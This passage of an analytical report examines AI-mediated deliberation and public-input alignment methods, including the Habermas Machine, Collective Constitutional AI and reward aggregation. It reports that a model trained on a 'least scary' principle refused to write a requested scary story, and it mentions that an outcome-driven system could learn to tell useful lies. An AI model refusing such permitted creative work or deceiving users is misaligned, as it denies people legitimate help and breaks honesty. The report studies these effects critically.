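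Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up by the developers, say that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win endorsement. But the election doesn't look for cross-group agreement. Suppose three members of the ministry's group A and two of group B would rate two drafts like this on a seven-point scale:

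| Draft | Each of the three from A | Each of the two from B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors may help dying patients to die, with strict safeguards. | 7 | 2 |
| No patient should want to die for lack of pain relief. | 6 | 6 |

The first draft wins by three votes to two. The second would win under a rule based only on the least satisfied person. An earlier version of the system tried such rules, but they require comparing how strongly different people feel, and people can exploit them by exaggerating. The 2026 paper lets organisers replace the voting rule. A ministry looking for shared values should do so, or at least require the final text to win a majority in each group.

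### How well the machine did

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and the test included no round of critiques. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words on average, against 105), but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

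In three other samples, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. People might like a revision merely because they have worked on it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then compare statements that used the critiques with statements that ignored them. People still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

The discussions also changed some people's positions. Before and after each discussion, members rated how far they agreed with a fixed claim such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured agreement within each group by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, which is equivalent to one person in a 3–2 group joining the larger side in about one of every five discussions. When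 372 other people rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, the score didn't rise.

So the mediation led to convergence that reading other people's views did not, but this effect may not depend on the AI. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

A sample of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population, then discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Agreement within groups rose again, and on five questions there was some evidence that opinion across the groups shifted in one direction. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but opinion on Brexit didn't change.

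### The minority's share of the text

To test whether the machine favoured majorities, Tessler and colleagues used a model that turns text into a list of numbers to place every opinion and group statement on a line from "no" to "yes". They then found the weighted average of the majority's and minority's positions that best matched the group statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Minority positions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority stood at +1 and the minority at −1, the revision would move the statement from 0.42 to 0.28.

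Dissenters' critiques evidently had an effect, but this measure can't distinguish a position that both sides accept from a midpoint that neither holds. The initial majority still grew more often than the minority, in 29% to 32% of discussions compared with 20% to 26%.

All these groups were small. Tessler and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that maximising endorsement in large groups might produce short, bland statements. They suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements ten at a time. Residents could inspect every stage. However, Mori's work on counting groups suggests that the result might depend on which residents sit together. His theorem covers votes on fixed options, but the machine writes new ones at each stage, so finding out would require reshuffling the tables and running the process again.

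### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

In a collective dialogue, participants write the statements and vote on them, and the language model mostly edits. Konya and colleagues used this method in their 2024 project with peacebuilders. The project's scoring rules and final 84% figure appear earlier in this report.

The organisers began with separate dialogues for Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, who might not have identified fully with either of the other groups. Each dialogue asked about values, hopes for the future and "red lines", meaning acts that participants would not commit or would not accept from the other side. Some answers matched. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. The organisers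 shared such results with all sides and report that this restored some trust.

One red line needed better wording. The Israeli participants would not accept any justification of the attack of 7 October 2023, and some people reviewing the results feared that this would rule out discussing why it happened. The reviewers, who included Israelis and Palestinians, decided without the help of a model that claiming the attack was right would cross the line, but explaining its causes would not.

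About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English:

1. Participants answered open questions anonymously and voted on one another's answers.
2. The organisers selected answers with support on all sides.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4 listed the distinct ideas in these answers and wrote a clear version of each, keeping participants' own phrases where it could.
4. Native speakers compared the results with the original answers, and representatives of each side asked for changes until they considered the set fair.
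5. Participants voted on every final statement and ranked the statements by how much they agreed with them.

The last step used no predicted votes. Five of the ten published statements show the range of the results:

| Statement, in short | Lowest agreement on any side |
|---|---|
| Both peoples have a right to self-determination | 96% |
| Everyone must condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
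| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| World leaders should recognise both sides' trauma | 90% |
| End the occupation and the expansion of settlements | 84% |

The rankings show how much each demand mattered to participants. A demand earned 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third, and the organisers averaged the scores so that each side counted equally. The ceasefire and hostage demand scored 0.88, while no other demand to world leaders exceeded 0.33. Since participants who didn't rank it first gave it at most half a point, at least three quarters of participants, averaged across the sides, must have ranked it first.

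Konya and colleagues acknowledge that searching for agreement tends to favour harmless or abstract statements. The line about human dignity is an example, but the ceasefire demand is not. Ending the occupation, one of the more specific political demands, had the lowest support of the ten, though it still passed easily. The project had no comparison group, so it is unknown whether experienced mediators would have done as well without the software. The organisers report that combining statements, which can take months in politically sensitive negotiations, took a few hours with the model.

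### Moral graphs

Words such as "freedom" are as ambiguous as "dignity" was in the earlier example, and Klingefjord (2024), in *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, points out that they don't say when or how they apply. The paper behind this talk, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), proposes a process that asks people for something more specific:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about a concrete case, such as a user who asks an AI system for advice on abortion. It turns the person's opinion into a "values card", which describes what the person thinks deserves attention when making that kind of choice.
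2. A model merges cards that describe the same value in different words.
3. Participants see a context and two cards, and judge whether someone who moved from the first value to the second would have become wiser.
4. The judgments form a "moral graph", in which each link records a context, a value and a wiser value.

The ministry could try this with the case of a patient who asks how long they have left to live. One card might read "tell the whole truth" and another "notice how much the patient wants to know". If most people in both A and B judged the second card wiser, the ministry would have found an agreement that it couldn't find in the votes on P, Q, R and S.

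OpenAI funded the first trial, which sampled 500 people to represent the US population. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. *OpenAI x DFT*, the developers' report, also claims that the process bridged divisions on topics such as abortion. These results are encouraging, but satisfaction with a process is weak evidence that it recorded people's values correctly.

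The main difficulty is that the interview may shape the value. A participant might accept S, that ending a patient's life is always wrong, and then, when the chatbot asks what deserves attention at a deathbed, say that patients may fear being a burden. A card about that fear could win wide support in group A, but it would leave out the prohibition the participant started with. The interview may have uncovered the reason behind the prohibition, or it may have changed the subject. The participant's approval of the card wouldn't show which happened, because people may approve of any sympathetic description of themselves.

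An organiser could test for the problem by randomly assigning participants to different interviewers, human or machine, and checking whether people with the same opinions end up with the same cards. The judgments of wisdom also need checking, because they can form a cycle, as majority preferences can. Whoever combines these judgments still needs an aggregation rule.

### Persuasion, vaguer wording or a better proposal

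When more people agree after a drafting process, they may have changed their minds, the new text may say less, or it may be a better proposal. The Habermas Machine's results don't all have the same explanation.

The eight-point rise concerned claims whose wording never changed, so vaguer drafting can't directly explain it. Good arguments may have changed people's reported positions, but so may social pressure. Members can infer the majority's view from a group statement, and Chen and colleagues found that people in the minority often give way to such information. Tessler and colleagues found no link between the share of statements that leaned towards the majority and how far members moved in that direction, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation from social pressure. They asked for positions again immediately after the discussions, so the experiment doesn't show whether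 the changes lasted.

The machine's 56% share against human mediators probably reflects somewhat better statements. Persuasion is a poor explanation, because the same people compared both texts. Vagueness is too, because outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, though they saw no difference in how fairly the texts summarised the opinions. But the researchers accept that members may endorse a text as a fair account of what they still disagree about, and that kind of endorsement doesn't reveal a shared value.

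A consultation could separate the three explanations with these comparisons:

| Possible explanation | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Votes on one fixed statement before the process, just after it and some weeks later |
| Vaguer wording | Support for the draft and for a more specific version of it, as in the checklist for vague agreement |
| A better proposal | Votes by new people on the draft and on the best statement that participants wrote themselves |

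New voters, such as those who rated the statements in Fish and colleagues' work on generative social choice, did not attend the discussion, so it can't have persuaded them.

### Critics of machine-drafted consensus

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation, so a system that maximises endorsement may work against the free discussion he had in mind. It also reports Palomo Hernández's point that the choice of target, training data and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. In the two drafts on assisted dying, for example, the group's "common ground" changes with the voting rule.

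Other critics object to the lack of contact between people. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. The developers concede in their 2026 paper that private mediation gives participants little chance to build trust, which they may need to carry out what they agreed.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, makes a more testable criticism. The rankings can't show whether members took in one another's views or the machine simply found wording that offended nobody. He proposes using the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Each person rates a list of considerations and ranks some policies. For each pair of people, the analyst calculates how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their rankings do:

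DRI = 1 − 2 × (average over pairs of |correlation of ratings − correlation of rankings|)

If two people's ratings correlate at −0.5 and their rankings at −0.4, the pair scores 0.8, because they disagree about as much on policies as on reasons. If their ratings correlate at −0.1 and their rankings at 0.8, the pair scores −0.8, because they want the same policies for unrelated or opposed reasons. The supporters of N who hoped for opposite effects on assisted dying might score this way. People who protect a species for different but compatible reasons could also get a low score, so the analyst would still have to read the reasons.

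Flechtner then applied the index to language models. In 1,980 runs, groups of five AI agents dealt with 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. A third of the runs were controls without discussion.

| Measure | AI groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, such as respect and reasons given (0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Rise in the index, with detailed instructions to deliberate | 0.03 | 0.10 |
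| Spread of opinion at the start | 6.5 | 18.8 |

The agents talked as politely and reasonably as people, but their initial opinions were about a third as spread out as people's, and the discussion did little to align their reasons with their choices. In a small follow-up, Flechtner gave the agents viewpoints taken from real participants. Their opinions then started further apart than people's, but the index still didn't rise.

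*Habermolt* (2026) proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives so that people don't have to keep reading, writing and coming back. Flechtner's results suggest that such representatives might hide the disagreements a consultation needs to find. He tested general-purpose models from late 2025, and models trained for this task might do better. His results are less relevant to the Habermas Machine, which he didn't test, because there people supply the opinions and vote on the result.

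*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) suggests having participants judge the text from systems that only draft, as the peacebuilders did in their final vote. The ministry could add a model's best draft to the list beside N, without saying who wrote either, and compare how many people in each group accept each one.

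## Putting the result to use

Even if most people in both groups accept N, the ministry's statement on pain relief, officials still have to write a budget, a guideline or a law. Governments and AI developers have tried to write rules from statements that opposing groups accepted.

### Taiwan's rules for Uber

Three Taiwanese ministries (transport, economic affairs and finance) asked for the 2015 Uber consultation, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). The groups for and against Uber both accepted compulsory insurance, and both agreed that the government should use the dispute to make taxi firms match Uber's quality of service. *from vTaiwan How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, by nishio, records 95% agreement with the statement on taxi service across all groups. Audrey Tang, who helped to run the process, took such points into talks with Uber, taxi drivers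 and experts. According to Tang's summary, Uber's drivers had to pay taxes, display their registration and show proof of insurance.

Accounts date the outcome differently, partly because it came in several steps:

- 27 August 2015: the points of consensus helped to set the agenda for a live-streamed public meeting, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*.
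- 23 May 2016: the government agreed to ratify the points, Shareable reports.
- 29 December 2016: the transport ministry launched a new category of taxi service, according to the Control Yuan's *調查報告* ("investigation report"), from Taiwan's public watchdog.
- 4 January 2017: an amendment to the Highway Act raised the maximum fine for unlicensed services from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million.
- February 2017: Uber stopped using private cars. It came back on 13 April with rental cars, another Control Yuan report says.
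- November 2019: the grace period for Uber's drivers to become legal taxi drivers ended, according to Taipei Times' *Rules for Uber drivers to take effect* (2019).

Much of the consensus ended up in the rules, though it took more than four years. Tang later described Uber as a registered taxi fleet that never undercuts the meter, and said that taxis no longer had to be yellow and could charge more when demand was high. But agreement wasn't the only influence, since the large fines aren't among the points Tang lists. Fortune (2016) quotes Uber calling the fines a rushed decision "taken without consultation", and in *Service Continues* Uber complains that the government also shut it out when revising the rules on rental cars. Uber had an obvious interest in making both complaints. A regulator would probably have demanded taxes, registration and insurance anyway, and nobody can say how different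 the law would have been without the consultation.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to write rules for a language model. Anthropic was training its models with Constitutional AI, a method that starts from a written list of principles. A model compares two answers under a principle such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive" and picks the one that fits better. Those choices guide the training, much as human ratings would.

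For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam. In a poll they cite, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded much of the public.

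The researchers wrote 21 seed statements and took seven of them from ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. Participants had to cast 30 votes, or vote on everything available, before they could add a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderators had removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and rules that training couldn't deliver, such as a duty to report crimes. The 38,252 votes come to about 38 per person, or 14% of the final list. (The paper gives the average as 34.)

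Polis's usual procedure produced two opinion groups. The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, the product of the two groups' agreement rates. Scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70, and the cut-off for the constitution was 0.723. Since neither rate can exceed 1, every statement above the cut-off had an estimated agreement of at least 72.3% in each group. If both groups agreed with such a statement at the same rate, that rate was at least 85%.

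That standard is demanding, but it came from matching the length of Anthropic's constitution. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in that constitution and went down the public list until they had 95 as well, because a constitution of similar length was more likely to work with the existing training method. If Anthropic's constitution had been half as long, they would have left out many of the public's ideas.

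The researchers then merged overlapping statements by hand, reducing ten statements about objectivity and bias to four, for example. They also rewrote each result as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This produced 75 principles. At least three researchers worked on the merging and settled their differences by consensus, but participants never voted on the merged versions.

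Small changes in wording can affect how a model behaves. The public constitution includes an instruction to choose the response that is "least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on this constitution declined, while the one trained on Anthropic's constitution told the story. People who want an AI that isn't scary may not have meant to stop it from writing scary fiction.

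Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the public's 75 principles beside the company's 58. About half of the concepts overlap. The public's list places more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often describes what the model should do than what it should avoid.

### Liberty and the common good

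Two of the failed statements were opposites. One was that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty before collective welfare. Both were seed statements, which the researchers had marked as potentially controversial, and both lacked support across the two groups.

The score is designed to leave both out, but the dispute remains. The public constitution still includes one principle on encouraging "the common good between humans" and another on respecting human autonomy and the right to freedom. Suppose a user asks whether to break quarantine to see a dying parent. The model can't fully serve both principles, and no participant voted on which comes first. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. So a question that had divided the public was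 settled in training, and outsiders can't find the decision written down anywhere.

They could instead have kept both statements as part of a proportional set and trained the model to explain each view when the two conflict. They could also have asked participants to judge cases like the quarantine, which would have shown how people rank the two values when they can't have both. One principle that did pass, on giving balanced information that reflects all sides, helps a model describe the dispute but helps less when the user wants to know what to do.

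Huang and colleagues suggest that the high level of agreement could mean public participation can transcend partisan divides. To measure division, they subtracted the gap between the agreeing and disagreeing shares from 1, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median was 0.25, which means a split of 87.5% to 12.5% if no one passed. But the selected principles include "as smart as possible" and "the most good qualities", which hardly anyone would reject. The researchers also accept that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it.

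### The two models compared

To test the effect of the new constitution, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. Both used the same data, number of training steps and random seeds.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as judged by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
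| Harmlessness, as judged by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, which are used in chess to predict who will win a game. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just significant. They label the row "harmfulness" in their table but treat it as harmlessness in their discussion, where they read it in favour of Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic's policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) overlooks this small difference and says that people found the two models equally harmless.

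The clearest gain was on bias. One test asks questions about people that can't be answered from the information given, and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes instead. The public's model relied on them less on all nine dimensions, including race, religion and age, with a comparatively large drop for disability. On another test, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers think this is because the model refused more often to give an opinion, while survey respondents seldom refuse.

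The models differed only in their constitutions, so it is reasonable to attribute these effects to the constitutions. This doesn't show whether the public's involvement mattered, since Anthropic's staff could have written the same 75 principles. The researchers also had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its principles.

The models used in the experiment are now several generations old. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and credited the experiment. OpenAI, which also funded the moral-graph trial, asked more than a thousand people around the world in 2025 how its models should behave, and changed some of the published rules they disagreed with. In both cases the company decided what to ask and which answers to adopt.

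### Training on pooled preferences

Developers also rely on a less visible kind of public input, the annotators' comparisons that train reward models. Under ideal conditions, as explained earlier, a reward model ranks answers as the Borda count does. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this happens even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics back to Zermelo, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for language models. The latter were interested in hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model can't see, such as the group an annotator belongs to.

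Suppose patients with a serious illness ask a chatbot how long they might live. Answer X gives the survival figures at once. Answer Y first asks how much the patient wants to know. A hundred annotators rate both from 0 to 10:

| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 7 | 6 |
| 40 people | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 4.6 | 7.2 |

The majority slightly prefers X and the minority strongly prefers Y, so Y has a much higher average. But the reward model is trained only on people's choices, and 60% chose X. With two answers, the Borda count matches the majority vote and ranks X first. The best-fitting reward for X is higher than the reward for Y by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, however strongly the minority prefers Y.

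Training can turn this small gap into a large difference in behaviour. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe,

chance of an answer ∝ (its chance before training) × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. If the model gave X and Y equally often at first, it gives X 60% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 5 and 98% when β is 10. The 40 people who dislike X would then almost never get the answer they want.

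The example assumes that people report mild preferences as reliably as strong ones. If they made more mistakes when the answers seemed nearly equal, their choices would carry some information about strength. Suppose each person's choices followed the reward model's formula, with their ratings as the rewards. The 60 people would then choose X only 73% of the time, and the 40 would almost never choose it. X would win 44% of comparisons overall, and the reward model would score Y higher. Real data probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and a developer can't easily tell where. Comparing averages has a different problem, because it assumes that a 9 means the same to everyone.

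### Methods that keep groups apart

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three things a developer might want from a model when people disagree. "Overton pluralism" means presenting the range of views people hold. "Steerable pluralism" means following a viewpoint the user or developer specifies. "Distributional pluralism" means giving each answer as often as people in some population would give it.

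Before pursuing any of these, a developer needs to know what the groups prefer. A mixture model can estimate this without being told who belongs to which group. Like the latent class models used for opinion groups, it assumes K hidden types of annotator, each with its own rewards rₖ and its own share wₖ of the population:

share preferring x to y = Σ wₖ / (1 + e^−(rₖ(x) − rₖ(y)))

The model needs several comparisons from each annotator. If each person compares only one pair, a 60–40 split in favour of X could come from two groups with firm, opposing views or from a hundred people who all lean slightly towards X, and the model can't reliably distinguish these cases.

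A mixture model describes the disagreement but doesn't say what to do about it. Applied to X and Y, the main options give these results:

| Aim | How often X appears | Average rating, the 60 | Average rating, the 40 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, pushed to the limit | Always | 7.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Highest average rating | Never | 6.0 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| Best outcome for the worst-off group | One time in three | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
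| Same shares as the population | 60% | 6.6 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| A separate model for each group | Always for the 60, never for the 40 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.8 |

To find the third row, let p be the chance of giving X. The 60 people then get an average of 6 + p and the 40 get 9 − 8p. The lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 1/3. This objective protects minorities that a pooled reward would ignore, but it has the same weakness as scoring statements by their lowest rate. If a tiny group rated every answer between 1 and 2, training would optimize only for raising that group's rating by a fraction of a point, however much this lowered everyone else's ratings. The objective also depends heavily on comparing ratings between people.

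Separate models do best in the table because neither group has to accept the other's answer. That works for matters of style or for how to break bad news, but not when an answer affects other people. If one group wants a chatbot to help with stalking and gets its own model, the people they stalk would still object. The system also has to identify which group a user belongs to. Letting the user choose is safer than guessing, since Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model given someone's demographic group may respond with stereotypes. And smaller groups supply less training data.

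A model can match the population's overall shares and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size in which 80% and 20% of people prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still gives A half the time overall, as people do, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Developers therefore have to check every group separately, and the more finely they divide people, the fewer respondents they have in each group to check against.

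The evidence on these methods is uneven. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that specified clearly enough both what the model should do and whose views it should match. None of the 29 tested whether a model presents the range of views held within a particular country or subgroup.

Halpern and colleagues also describe Nash learning, which doesn't use reward scores. It looks for a way of answering that wins at least half the time against any other. This helps when majority preferences form a cycle. In the earlier cycle of honesty, kindness and autonomy, the method would use all three equally often. But if people report mild and strong preferences in the same way, it would still choose X over Y, because 60% of people prefer X.

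### When a shared value is wrong

A value can have majority support in every group and still be wrong. If 90% of each of two groups agreed that parents should hit children who misbehave, the statement would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, well above the cut-off in Collective Constitutional AI, even though children had no vote. Animals, future generations and people in other countries would have no vote either, and adding another opinion group of adults may not help any of them.

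Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object to training AI on people's preferences because a system that faithfully reflected objectionable views would spread them further. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide, including majorities in some countries, think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. They also cite surveys in Iraq and Lebanon in which fewer than half of respondents said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable. Their surveys in which most people say that hiring through connections is common are weaker evidence, since someone can report a practice without approving of it.

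They propose a fixed "floor" under which a system should aim for competence, judged by results rather than users' approval, while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, it may adapt to local customs and to real trade-offs, such as the one between growth and conservation. They treat honesty as a limit rather than one goal among several because a system that aimed only for results would learn to tell useful lies, such as exaggerating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it.

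One reply is that democratic decisions have an authority that a developer's list of principles lacks. Kazeev and Phan answer that a fair process can produce a bad rule, and that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. This seems right, but it doesn't give anyone else the authority to overrule majorities. Another reply is that the floor reflects one culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of it comes from within a tradition, but argue that each part can be checked against something other than popularity. Accuracy can be checked against the facts, competence against results, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

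Their floor rules out less than they need it to. By their own count, hitting children at home is still legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity. Such laws can be predictable and still be cruel. Requiring accuracy would stop a system from denying that physical punishment harms children, but a parent could accept the evidence and still think obedience matters more. To rule out these views, the floor would need a moral principle, such as a child's right not to be hit, and nothing outside morality can confirm such a principle the way an experiment confirms a fact. Other writers base the limits on human rights instead, which deals with these cases more directly and makes the moral choice more explicit.

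Somebody has to choose the limits. Kazeev and Phan would have developers publish them with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge them. They also concede that developers can't enforce honesty perfectly, because users would abandon an assistant that refused to write a sales pitch. Somebody therefore also has to decide how much spin to allow. Voting on the limits doesn't avoid the problem, because the voters might be the people the limits are meant to restrain.

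Consultations already have limits, even if organisers don't call them that. The moderators in Collective Constitutional AI removed hateful statements before counting any agreement with them. The ministry could set its limits openly by announcing before the vote which legal rights of patients it will not override, and by listing every statement it removes and the reason. If it waited until it had seen the results, people would suspect it of inventing a limit to avoid a result it disliked. If both groups then voted to deny pain relief to prisoners, the ministry could record the vote and refuse to act on it, and anyone who thought it had misjudged the law could go to court. People who object to a limit in an AI company's constitution usually have no comparable court to go to.
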